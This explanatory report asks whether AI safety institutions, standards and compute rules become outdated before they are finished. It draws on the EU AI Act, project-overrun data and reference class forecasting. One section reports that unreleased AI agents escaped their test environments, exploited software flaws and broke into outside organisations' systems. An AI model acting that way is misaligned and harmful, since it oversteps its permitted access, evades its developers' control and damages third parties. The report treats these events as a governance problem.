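# Will AI safety institutions and infrastructure be outdated before they are finished?

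## What is being built, and what would make it outdated?

AI safety institutions are the organisations, laws and technical rules that governments and independent groups use to try to prevent advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm. Most are new. In 2023, Britain founded the first state body for testing the most capable AI models, and the European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, has applied in stages since February 2025. Building these institutions takes years, while the models they deal with change within months, so an institution can be outdated by the time it is ready.

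### Three kinds of safety project

A safety project is an evaluation body, a safety standard or a compute governance regime that people are still building. None of these has an obvious point of completion, so each needs its own definition of "finished".

An evaluation body is an organisation, public or independent, that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. One example is Britain's AI Security Institute, which was set up in 2023 under a different name. Such a body keeps hiring staff and writing tests for as long as it exists, so "finished" can only mean that it has run its first test on the kind of model it was set up to examine, not just that its launch has been announced.

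Safety standards are documents that set out how to do something properly, such as managing a product's risks. The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing a set for the Act and are behind schedule. These standards count as finished only when they are published, because a draft may help a company plan but doesn't give it the presumption of compliance.

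Compute governance means governing AI through the chips and computing power it needs. The AI Act, for example, sets a training compute threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses a "systemic risk", and it gives the developer extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. Such a rule is finished when somebody can enforce it, which may be long after it becomes law. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, did not gain the power to demand documents, run evaluations and seek fines of up to 3% of global turnover until August 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

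### Outdated, as opposed to late or weak

A project is late once it passes its planned date, and unfinished until it meets the standard of completion for its type. It is ineffective if it does not do its job, whatever the reason. A design is outdated if it would have done its job in the conditions that existed when it was chosen, but fails now because AI, or the situation around AI, has changed since.

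The AI Office has weaknesses that are different from being outdated. The unit with the new powers had 36 people when it received them, according to The Next Web. If that is too few, the Office is ineffective, and more staff would help. In an interview for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, described another weakness: a company that faces a restriction on one model can say that it has shut the model down and moved to a different one. That loophole would exist even if AI stopped changing. Lateness can contribute to being outdated, because AI keeps changing during the delay, but a project can be late without being outdated, or outdated despite being on time.

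There are at least five ways for a project to become outdated.

- The test becomes too easy. Models passed the human baseline on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests from 2018, so quickly that researchers issued a harder successor in 2019.
- The proxy stops tracking risk. A training compute threshold counts operations during training, but developers can now also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer over each answer, which the count leaves out.
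- The scope misses the place where risk now arises. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover developers' internal testing, although AI agents have escaped from such tests.
- Politics replaces the body. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- Events overtake the need. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into another company's systems, and the AI Office received its enforcement powers the month after.

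The example of events overtaking a project is mild, because enforcement was still needed after the break-in. Events would completely overtake a project if the accident it was meant to prevent had already happened and could not be repaired, or if another measure had already solved the problem.

These failures differ in who can fix them. An evaluation body can write a harder test itself, but changing a law's scope requires a legislature. The AI Act is now the clearest example of a law whose scope is disputed.

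### The AI Act and the agents that escaped

In mid-2026 several AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, got out of the closed environments where developers were testing them. The Next Web reported that two OpenAI models exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The models were unreleased and left their test environment without human direction, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google said that one of its Gemini models, while taking a cybersecurity test, had looked up information on the internet, guessed login details and got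 into three real companies' systems.

Whether the AI Act covers any of this depends largely on Article 2(8). According to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The recital behind this exemption cites support for innovation and the freedom of science. However, testing "in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion". Nobody planned to test these agents on Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether an escape turns a closed test into a real-world one.

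Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the law doesn't cover the developers. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," he said in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks the law "never envisaged" such escapes, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say a developer puts an agent into service when the agent breaks out.

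The Commission disagrees, but its statements differ. An official told Euronews that the Act would not be enforced during testing, but would become enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. In its reply to Soares, the Commission said more broadly that developers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The two statements are compatible only if developers have duties during testing that nobody will enforce until something goes wrong. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares also interviewed, sees no clear consensus. Gori pointed out that the Act is product legislation, and that its central concepts concern the moment when a product reaches the market.

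The most detailed legal treatment, Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), narrows the gap somewhat by reading Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. On that reading, a developer that sets a new model to work for its own staff has arguably put it into service, and the Act applies. The Act could then cover periods like the six months when OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally before its release. A model used only for testing would stay outside. Pistillo also examines Article 2(6), a separate exemption for models that serve scientific research alone, and borrows from EU chemicals law the idea that scientific research takes place "under controlled conditions". A test that an agent can escape does not seem to meet that condition. But that argument applies to Article 2(6), and the developers' better defence is Article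 2(8), where Pistillo finds it unclear which activities before deployment the exemption covers.

The exemption was mostly reasonable at first but has become outdated. Exempting models until they reached the market made sense while a model under test could do little outside the laboratory. It stopped making sense when models learned to find and exploit flaws in other people's software. Lawmakers could have foreseen part of the problem, because developers were already using powerful models internally before the Act passed.

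The Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January, according to the Bloomberg report that Stanciuc summarised. Lawmakers and legal experts are also debating whether to update the Act itself, which would take time.

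### Why rules fall behind

Law changes more slowly than technology, which scholars of regulation call the pacing problem. The AI Act is an example. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and more than five years passed between the proposal and the first day of enforcement against developers of the most advanced models. An amendment may take less time, but it goes through the same institutions.

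Even if parliaments could legislate in a week, they would still face a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in the life of a technology, it is easy to change course, but nobody knows what the effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is so embedded that it is hard to change. Lawmakers who act early therefore have to guess, however fast they work. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) adds that by the time anyone formally identifies a failure in an AI system, the underlying models have gone through several generations. The drafters of the research exemption had no cases of escaped agents to learn from. Lawmakers now have such cases, but to act on them they would have to reopen a law that companies and regulators have spent years preparing for.

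*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) examines how widely European experts share this pessimism, using a Policy Delphi. A Delphi study questions a panel in successive rounds, usually to bring its members towards agreement, but the policy version is looser and aims to bring out the range of opinion. Invitations went to 203 people in April 2024, and both rounds were finished by the middle of that year. Twenty-two experts answered the first round and nineteen the second. Twelve answered both, so 29 people took part in total. Most came from universities, think tanks and EU institutions, and very few from industry.

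One statement in the first round was that AI development over the next ten years "will be too fast for governments to keep up, resulting in regulatory gaps". Of the 22 respondents, 81% thought this likely (45%) or very likely (36%), and the other four chose the middle of the scale. The same panel was much less sure whether the AI Act's risk-based approach would prove future-proof. About a third thought it would, about a quarter thought it would not, and the rest were neutral.

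The 81% is useful as a record of what people close to the subject expected, but for little else. It represents eighteen people, and roughly one in nine of those invited to respond did so. It also predates the escapes of 2026, so the respondents were not reacting to them.

One of these experts rejected the premise, writing that regulation does lag behind innovation but that the argument is old and "not universally true", particularly for laws that avoid naming specific technologies. On this view, regulation sets out the values that new technologies must conform to, so it doesn't have to keep up with them. This is partly right, because a duty to assess and reduce serious risks can survive many generations of models. But the research exemption names no technology either. Its drafters tied it to arrival on the market, and the risk moved to an earlier stage. Neutral wording protects a law much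 better against new kinds of machine than against a change in where the danger arises.

In the second round, Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep European AI regulation flexible and future-proof. Enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities were rated as important by 84% of respondents, and updates through secondary legislation, which is quicker to pass than a new act, by 78%. Fewer respondents, 61%, rated a technology-neutral definition of AI as important. These experts cared more about having competent people to apply and revise the law than about drafting it perfectly.

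### If the work never ends

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, would object to the word "finished". *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* argues against the belief that there will be one critical moment when humanity either secures a safe future or loses it. If AI transforms the world and humanity survives, Casper argues, either a single coalition will monopolise the technology or it will spread. Casper expects it to spread, as transformative technologies have before, including to people who are reckless or malicious. The main analogy is nuclear technology, which reliably does what its users want, yet the danger of nuclear war persists for institutional reasons. On this view, safety is a permanent struggle to maintain checks, and the priorities are government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparedness for disasters. The AI Act is already somewhat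 open-ended in this way. *Testbed Europe* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, describes it as a space for "perpetual experimentation" and argues that this makes it less stable.

A reader of Casper's essay argued that the challenge will last a few decades at most, because systems much smarter than people would solve most coordination problems and make worries about present-day institutions obsolete. Casper answered that this would require AI to become so powerful that ordinary institutions lose control, which Casper thinks is unlikely. The disagreement matters less than it seems for a safety project being built now, because even a few decades would include many generations of models.

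Casper is probably right about institutions. But an institution works through particular tests, editions and rules, and each of these has a date when someone finalized its design and a date when it came into use. Its useful life runs from the first date until AI has changed so much that the design no longer does its job. So we can still ask whether each version comes into use within its useful life, and whether its replacement comes soon enough.

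Suppose, using invented numbers, that a standard takes two years to write after its design is fixed, and that its writers fix the design of the next edition on the day the current one appears. Each edition is then in force from two to four years after its design was fixed. If a design stays up to date for four years after it is fixed, every edition is up to date the whole time it is in force. If it stays up to date for three years, each edition is up to date for only the first of its two years in force. If it stays up to date for two years, every edition is outdated when it appears, even though the writers never stop working.

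## How late do large projects usually finish, and why?

There are too few AI safety institutions to say how late such projects usually are. Roads, power stations and software have a much longer record, and most of what researchers know about their delays comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen. According to *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business, his database covers more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries, going back to 1910.

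*How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) reports that nearly 48% of these projects finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. These percentages depend heavily on the sample. Saïd Business School's *How large are megaprojects* gives 27%, 2.8% and 0.2% for a smaller set of 3,022 projects. The 8.5% doesn't tell us what share of projects were late, because it leaves out projects that finished on time but over budget. It also doesn't show how late the late projects were.

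### Most of the data is about cost

For safety projects, delays matter more than cost overruns, but researchers have mostly studied costs. *Schedule delays of major projects* (Park, 2021) noted that delays had received little attention, and that is still largely true. The newest analysis of the database, *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026), compares 11,011 projects of 23 types on cost alone, although the team also collects schedule data.

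The cost figures below come from that analysis. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compiles the schedule figures from separate studies, except the one for nuclear power, which comes from Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book, as quoted in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*.

| Project type | Projects with cost data | Mean cost overrun | Share over budget by more than 50% | Mean schedule overrun |
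|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% | – |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% | 23% (all transport) |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% | 23% (all transport) |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% | – |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% | 74% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% | 65% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% | – |

The 74% for hydroelectric dams comes from *Cost overruns and delays in energy megaprojects* (Callegari, Szklo and Schaeffer, 2018), which focuses on very large dams built recently in Brazil. An older study of large dams around the world found a mean schedule overrun of 45%. One critic told ENR, an engineering magazine, that the older study's data, which run from 1934 to 2007, go back too far because forecasting has improved since. The Brazilian dams don't suggest much improvement, though they are from only one country. A Boston University study of 662 energy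 projects in 83 countries found that they took almost two years longer than planned on average, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

Two features of the data probably make these overruns look smaller than they are. Flyvbjerg's team includes only projects with good written records, and organisations that keep good records probably manage their projects better too. The team also measures each project from the final decision to invest until it goes into use, so any years of argument before the decision don't count. Timing the AI Act from its entry into force would likewise leave out the more than three years between the Commission's proposal and that date.

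### Information technology is the closest comparison

Information technology (IT) projects are the type in the database most like AI safety projects. Both involve little physical construction, depend on scarce specialists, must fit in with other organisations' work, and have requirements that change during the project.

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) examined 1,471 IT projects with an average cost of $167 million. Public agencies ran 92% of them, and 83% were in the United States. The mean cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six was a "black swan", and these projects overran their budgets by 200% on average and their schedules by almost 70%. Their cost overruns alone add 33 percentage points to the mean, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average.

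The best figure for ordinary lateness comes from *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012), which covers 1,355 public-sector IT projects. The typical project met its budget but took 24% longer than planned. Among the 18% with the worst cost overruns, the median schedule overrun was 41%. The projects lasted 35 months on average. For a project planned to take that long, a 24% overrun means a delay of about eight months, and a 41% overrun means about fourteen. Estimates differ even within the same research group. *Double Whammy* (2013), a working paper from that group, reports a schedule overrun of 55% in three out of four projects.

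The largest study, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, of which 4,677 had both an estimated and an actual cost. The median project cost exactly what its planners had estimated, while the mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate. In the most extreme case, a small software job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000. The study leaves out abandoned projects because organisations rarely keep final figures for them.

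The two later studies differ on whether longer projects have larger cost overruns. In the 2012 data, each extra year of duration added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost overrun. In the larger 2022 sample, cost overruns did not differ significantly between short, medium and long projects, so the common advice to keep IT projects short has less support than it seems to.

### Why the average misleads

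In an invented example, ten organisations each plan to write a standard in 24 months. Nine finish 3 months late, and the tenth finishes 93 months late. The average delay is 12 months, or 50% of the planned time, but none of the ten was about a year late. Without the tenth organisation, the average would be 3 months. A planner who uses the 12-month average to extend the next project's schedule will usually allow nine months too many, but will allow almost seven years too few if the project is delayed as long as the tenth.

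Something similar happens with real projects. In a sample of 245 large dams, *Big is Fragile* (2016) found a mean cost overrun of 96% and a median of 27%. For IT projects, the mean cost overrun was 27% in the 2011 study, 80% in the 2022 study and 73% in the 2026 study. Differences between the samples explain some of this variation, but a mean that depends on a few enormous overruns also shifts whenever the sample changes.

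Statisticians call this a fat tail: extreme outcomes are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. In the 2022 study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that IT costs follow a power law, which is one kind of fat-tailed distribution. They also fitted a power law to the schedules of 962 projects. Their curve starts at projects that took 1.08 times as long as planned. Among these, the chance that a project takes more than *x* times as long as planned is

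(1.08 / *x*)^2.3

According to this formula, about 24% of projects that run at least 8% late will take more than twice as long as planned, and about 10% will take more than three times as long. Projects in this group take a median of 46% longer than planned and a mean of 91% longer.

A smaller exponent means a fatter tail. The exponent for IT costs is 1.3, so cost has a much fatter tail than time. The variance is infinite when the exponent is 2 or less. The mean is also infinite when the exponent is 1 or less, and a sample's average then tends to keep rising as more projects are added. Flyvbjerg's 2026 analysis puts the cost exponent at 0.97 for all projects except the four most modular types, such as solar farms. Time may have a thinner tail because sponsors cancel projects that are years late, and cancelled projects drop out of the data.

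The schedule curve is less certain than the cost curve because it comes from about a fifth as many projects, and the statistical test only failed to rule out a power law. An earlier study of 106 software projects at a single company found that they took twice as long on average as planned, and that their schedules fitted a lognormal distribution, whose extreme tail is thinner than a power law's. Schedules did not fit a bell curve in either study.

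### Bias or honest error?

Flyvbjerg thinks planners are the main cause of overruns. Some are too optimistic. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this in 1979 as the planning fallacy: people forecast a project by imagining its steps and ignore how long similar projects took. Other planners hide the true figures to get a project approved, which Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation. Reference class forecasting, which starts from the outcomes of past projects, is meant to correct both problems.

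Peter Love, Lavagnon Ika and Jeffrey Pinto, who also study project management, give more weight to complexity, uncertainty and the limits of forecasting. According to a review by Cantarelli and colleagues, they argue that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and that the many people who work on a large project's estimate can correct each other's biases. Pinto also objects that correcting a forecast with past averages doesn't explain why the earlier projects overran. The review has authors from both camps, since Pinto is one of them and Cantarelli has written papers with Flyvbjerg. It concludes that the science is "far from settled".

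The dispute became heated in 2018, when Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui published a paper that called Flyvbjerg's findings "myths" and "fake news". They argued that the sample was unrepresentative, that overruns should be measured from the signing of contracts, and that changes in a project's scope explain much of the extra cost. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that the sample was unrepresentative, as their first study had already stated, and that the true overruns were probably worse. They measured from the decision to build because they wanted to know whether decision makers had accurate information. They agreed that scope changes cause overruns, but argued that the root cause is bias, because planners know that scope changes happen and keep underestimating them.

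Their strongest evidence is that most of the errors are underestimates of cost. They argued that honest mistakes would produce about as many overestimates as underestimates, but 86% of the transport projects in their data went over budget. In one of Love's own studies, 55 of 58 Australian projects did. The reply also cites interviews in which planners admitted to distorting figures. One told the transport scholar Martin Wachs about repeatedly lowering cost estimates to please a local politician who wanted a federal grant.

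This evidence rules out purely random error, but honest planners can also make errors in one direction. Suppose a project needs five parts, each with a 50% chance of being ready by its planned date, independently of the others. None of those dates is optimistic, but all five parts will be ready on time in only one case in 32, so the project is almost certain to be late.

Links between tasks can also turn a small delay into a large one. *Local network growth* (2026) used the schedules of 77 real construction projects, each with about 100 to 16,000 tasks. In its model, a delay passes to the next task only if it is longer than the spare time between the two. Delays stay local below a certain threshold, but above it they can spread through the whole project.

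Flyvbjerg's group explains the fat tail in IT in a similar way. For the 2022 paper, they simulated projects with 300 components. About half the components had no links to others, while one had links to 75. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component went over budget and passed the overrun on to the components linked to it. The resulting project overruns were consistent with a power law, even though the size of the first overrun was drawn uniformly from a range. The simulation shows that links between components are enough to produce a fat tail without any bias, though not that they produced the one in the data.

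IT projects went under budget about as often as over. By the test that Flyvbjerg's group used in its 2018 reply to Love, that looks like honest error, at least for cost. Schedules are different, because the typical public-sector IT project finished 24% late.

Both sides are probably right about different parts of the record. Bias explains well why the typical plan is too short, since planners who have seen many late projects could allow for delay but often don't. Links between tasks better explain why a few projects overrun far more than the rest. Ika, Love and Pinto argued in 2022 that bias and error together explain more than either does alone. A more honest forecast corrects an overly optimistic date, but it doesn't speed up the work. That requires fewer links between tasks or more spare time between them.

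### Which causes would affect a safety project?

Optimism would affect a safety project at least as much as an IT project, because planners have little experience building one and few past cases to check their plans against. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that IT projects whose staff described them as unique were three times as likely to become black swans. People who build AI safety institutions have better reason than most to call their work unique, so they can easily ignore other projects' records.

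Deliberate distortion probably matters less. A planner who wants a federal grant for a railway gains from understating its cost, but a standards committee doesn't compete against rival bids. Politicians still gain from promising early dates, because a law looks more workable if its standards seem likely to be ready on time.

Dependencies between tasks are a serious problem for standards and compute governance. A company can't follow a standard for testing a model until the standard defines the risks to test for, and a regulator can't enforce a rule about chips until somebody can count the chips. Outside suppliers also cause delays. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) modeled nuclear construction and attributed 40% of the schedule overrun, but only 11% of the cost overrun, to equipment suppliers. Similarly, when an evaluation body waits for a developer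 to give it access to a model, the delay may cost little money, so cost data wouldn't show it.

Changes in scope are likely to be a worse problem for AI safety projects than for almost any project in the database, because AI changes while people are writing rules for it, whereas the ground under a railway stays much the same during construction. People running a safety project can revise the design to keep up and finish later, or keep the design and risk finishing something outdated.

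Projects can also lose funding. Budzier and Flyvbjerg report that half of public-sector IT projects lost an average of 75% of their budgets over four years. A safety project that depends on one government's support faces the same risk after an election.

### When a late project is still worth having

An overrun doesn't prove that a project was a mistake. Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, points out that the database, which is not openly accessible, records construction costs and first-year demand. These show whether a forecast was wrong, but not whether the project was worthwhile. Välilä, an economist at the European Investment Bank, simulated a project that cost 43% more than forecast and drew 17% less demand, the averages for 1,603 projects. The project was still worthwhile in 87.5% of 1,000 runs with varying assumptions about benefits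 and discount rates.

However, Välilä assumed that each project would stay in use for 25 years. In the middle of Välilä's range, planners expect each year's benefits to equal 30% of the planned cost. After the overrun and the shortfall in demand, such a project needs almost six years of use to repay its cost, even before discounting. A safety project, unlike a bridge, may not stay useful for that long.

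Some projects are never finished. In May 1996 Britain's Benefits Agency and Post Office Counters awarded a £1 billion contract to change how 17 million people collected their benefits. According to Budzier and Flyvbjerg, the two organisations abandoned the project in May 1999, when the software was still unfinished and the latest forecast put it three years behind schedule. The project's failure doesn't show that its design was outdated.

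The satellite phone network Iridium became outdated before it was ready. Motorola engineers conceived it in 1987, when mobile phones worked in few places and a business traveller might have paid a lot for one that worked anywhere. The network cost about $5 billion and opened in November 1998, only weeks after its target date. By then, ordinary mobile networks covered most of the places those travellers went, with smaller phones and cheaper calls. Iridium filed for bankruptcy in August 1999. The satellites worked, and new owners later bought them for about $25 million. They found customers, including the US military, in places that ordinary networks didn't reach.

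## Can reference class forecasting be applied to institutions, regimes and standards?

Governments use reference class forecasting mostly for construction, where records of past projects are plentiful. Anyone who wants to forecast a safety project this way has to borrow records from other fields.

### The inside view and the outside view

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Daniel Kahneman's story of a team writing a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long the team would need to finish, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had fared from the same stage, the team's expert on curriculum development recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway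 and finished eight years later, but hardly anyone used the curriculum.

The members first answered by thinking about their own project and imagining the steps ahead, which Kahneman and Tversky called the inside view. The expert's second answer came from the outside view, which uses only the results of similar projects. A planner can't list every resignation or dispute in advance, but such things delayed the earlier teams too, so those teams' results already include the effect. The expert knew those results when making the first estimate, but didn't use them until somebody asked about them.

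This project resembles an AI safety project more than any railway project does. A committee was writing a text on a new subject and took so long that the text may have lost its purpose, although Flyvbjerg doesn't explain why schools ignored it.

### From ten past projects to a date

Flyvbjerg divides the method into three steps. The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects, large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new project for a fair comparison. The forecaster then establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and finally places the new project in that distribution, treating it as a typical member of the class unless there is hard evidence that it is more or less risky than the others.

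Suppose a committee plans to write a standard in 24 months, and the forecaster has records of ten similar projects. The numbers in this example are invented. The bottom row shows how long the new standard would take if it overran by the same percentage as each past project.

| Past project | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule overrun | −5% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 75% | 110% | 300% |
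| New standard (months) | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 30 | 34 | 36 | 42 | 50 | 96 |

Five of the ten projects overran by 25% or less, so the committee has a 50% chance of finishing within 24 × 1.25 = 30 months. Eight of the ten overran by 75% or less, so it has an 80% chance of finishing within 24 × 1.75 = 42 months. Forecasters call these durations the P50 and the P80. If work starts on 1 January 2027, the planned finish is the end of December 2028, the P50 is the end of June 2029 and the P80 is the end of June 2030.

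A committee that promises the P80 date still has a one in five chance of missing it, possibly by years. With only ten projects, a single project can also shift the forecast. If project 8 had overrun by 100% instead of 75%, the P80 date would be six months later.

### How well the method has done

Britain adopted reference class forecasting for large transport projects in 2004, and several other governments have used it since. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles about it from 2001 to 2025 and found the results generally positive. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, for instance, it improved cost forecasts, especially before the design was complete. Other statistical methods did better once there were detailed designs. The method therefore suits safety projects, whose planners need a date long before they know the details.

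In another study, which used 23 finished construction projects, reference class forecasting was more accurate than two common alternatives: simulating a project many times with random variations, and extrapolating from its progress so far. But a separate study by the same researchers found this advantage only when the past projects closely resembled the new one.

The 61 articles provide limited evidence, since many examine a single project and most are about cost. A 2017 literature review found no statistically validated test of the method outside engineering. Claims about the method's accuracy for committees and regulators therefore rest mostly on inference.

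Iceland's road administration is the best-known case where the method made little difference. *Reference Class Forecasting in Icelandic Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Fridgeirsson, 2016) used one class of 65 road projects and another of 11 bridges and underpasses. Average cost overruns were only 6% and 7%, and the results were inconclusive. This is weak evidence against the method, because it corrects for optimism and these planners had little to correct. They had also built many roads before, while nobody planning an AI safety project has comparable experience with such projects.

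In a more worrying Danish case, a researcher followed a public project worth several billion kroner and found that the method did not improve its cost estimates, because the people producing them were still under political pressure. Planners can also game the correction. A committee chair who wants to promise two years, and knows the ministry will add 50% to any estimate, can submit 16 months. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend that separate teams make the estimate and the adjustment.

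They also think the outside view may work best in combination with the inside view. In one set of simulated projects, forecasts that started from the reference class and then adjusted for the particular project had smaller errors than forecasts from either view alone. Such combinations have had little testing on real projects.

Even an accurate forecast can lead to a bad decision. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022), in *Is there a net economic loss from employing reference class forecasting*, examined how the method would have affected 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. It would have stopped some dams that wasted money, but also some good ones, and the benefits lost would have exceeded the losses avoided. Errors in the dams' estimated value depended mainly on errors in estimated benefits, and only weakly on errors in estimated costs.

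A government could make the same mistake with a safety project by cancelling it because the P80 date looks too distant. Whether to cancel also depends on how much the project would still be worth by then. The method is more useful for setting a realistic date and deciding what to do in the meantime.

### Broad classes and narrow ones

The choice of reference class can greatly change a forecast. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) gives schedule overruns for 1,318 IT projects worldwide and separately for 36 in Britain. The median overrun was zero worldwide and 51% in Britain. Worldwide, 80% of projects overran by 58% or less, while the equivalent figure for Britain was 140%.

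For a British evaluation body with a 24-month plan, the worldwide class gives a P50 of 24 months and a P80 of 38 months, while the British class gives a P50 of 36 months and a P80 of 58 months. The British projects are more similar to the new one, and 20 to 30 projects are enough for meaningful insights, according to the report. But a sample of 36 projects can easily contain an unusual number of failures, especially if people keep more records of troubled projects.

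Choosing a reference class involves a trade-off that has no general solution. A study of 52 projects, which Cantarelli and colleagues cite, found that matching past projects on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but left fewer projects in each class, which made the results less reliable.

One practical approach is to start with several narrow classes and merge those that look alike. Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*, did this for a planned deep underground repository in Switzerland, which had no adequate precedent. They had schedule data for 23 nuclear waste stores, 177 nuclear power plants and 23 underground mines. The median overrun was 40% or 41% for each nuclear type and 50% for both groups of mines, and the differences were not statistically significant.

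The reference class combines 200 nuclear projects and excludes the mines, whose cost overruns were different. Its schedule overrun is 40% at the 50th percentile and 104% at the 80th. Combining waste stores with power plants was reasonable, but the tests don't prove that they are alike. With only 9 stores of one kind and 14 of the other, the tests could have missed a fairly large difference.

Planners of nuclear fusion plants have an even harder problem, because nobody has built such a plant. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a proposal to compare fusion plants with projects of similar novelty and complexity in any industry. Forecasters of safety projects have to make similar comparisons.

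### Do safety projects belong in any class?

The most obvious objection to using reference class forecasting for AI safety projects is that they lack precedents. Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view helps most with non-routine projects, because planners are most optimistic about these. But by "non-routine" he means new to the people in charge, and most such projects use technology that others already know well. He accepts that choosing a reference class is harder when the technology itself is unfamiliar, which may limit how far his argument applies to AI safety projects.

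AI safety projects partly resemble earlier projects. Governments have founded many regulators, committees have written thousands of standards, and states have ratified hundreds of treaties. Hiring, voting and ratification probably take about as long for AI as for other subjects. But AI is a newer subject, and researchers are still working out how to measure dangerous capabilities in models that keep changing. Past records don't include any extra delay this causes, so a forecast based on them is more likely to be too short than too long.

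People who insist that their project is different may also be showing what researchers call uniqueness bias. Some projects are unusual, but that justifies ignoring the record of past projects only if the difference would change how long the work takes. A shortage of experts and a changing subject would make a safety project slower than others in its reference class. A frightening accident might make it faster by pushing politicians to agree.

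Unlike a bridge, an institution has no completion date, but a forecaster can instead use the date of an evaluation body's first test or of a standard's publication. The forecaster also needs to choose the starting date carefully. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure overruns from the formal decision to build, but they note that the real decision often comes much earlier, and that overruns look larger when measured from it.

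A safety project's useful life starts when its designers settle the design, but existing records rarely start at that point. Treaty records often start at signature and defence records at a programme's launch, so a forecaster has to adjust for the difference or accept a rough answer.

Reaching consensus is also different from construction. A builder who falls behind can hire a second crew, but adding members to a committee may only create more disagreement. Regional trade agreements take 28 months to negotiate on average, and *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), which analysed 88 agreements, found that negotiations take longer when more countries take part. This is a good reason not to forecast a treaty or a standard from roads and dams alone, but a forecaster can still apply the method by using a class of treaties or committees instead.

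Budzier and colleagues argue that the method covers even risks that nobody has thought of, because such risks affected past projects too. Critics, including Peter Love and Jeffrey Pinto, reply that past data can measure known risks but not true uncertainty. Both claims are partly right. The record includes surprises, but only the kinds that past projects met, at the rate they met them. A railway planner can usually assume that this rate will continue, but someone writing rules for AI has much less reason to assume it.

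### What the candidate classes suggest

An international compute governance regime might need a treaty. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists the dates when 50 international agreements were adopted and took effect. The median gap was 3.56 years for agreements on intellectual property and 1.86 years for the other 21, which cover subjects such as climate change, cybercrime and outer space. Calculated from these dates, the P80 for those 21 is about three years, after correcting the year the landmine treaty took effect from 2009 to 1999.

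These figures exclude the time spent on negotiations. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) reports that the Council of Europe's convention on AI took roughly two years to negotiate before it opened for signature in September 2024. Adding the median wait of 1.86 years brings the total to almost four years. This total is only rough, because a treaty that takes a typical time to negotiate may not take a typical time to ratify.

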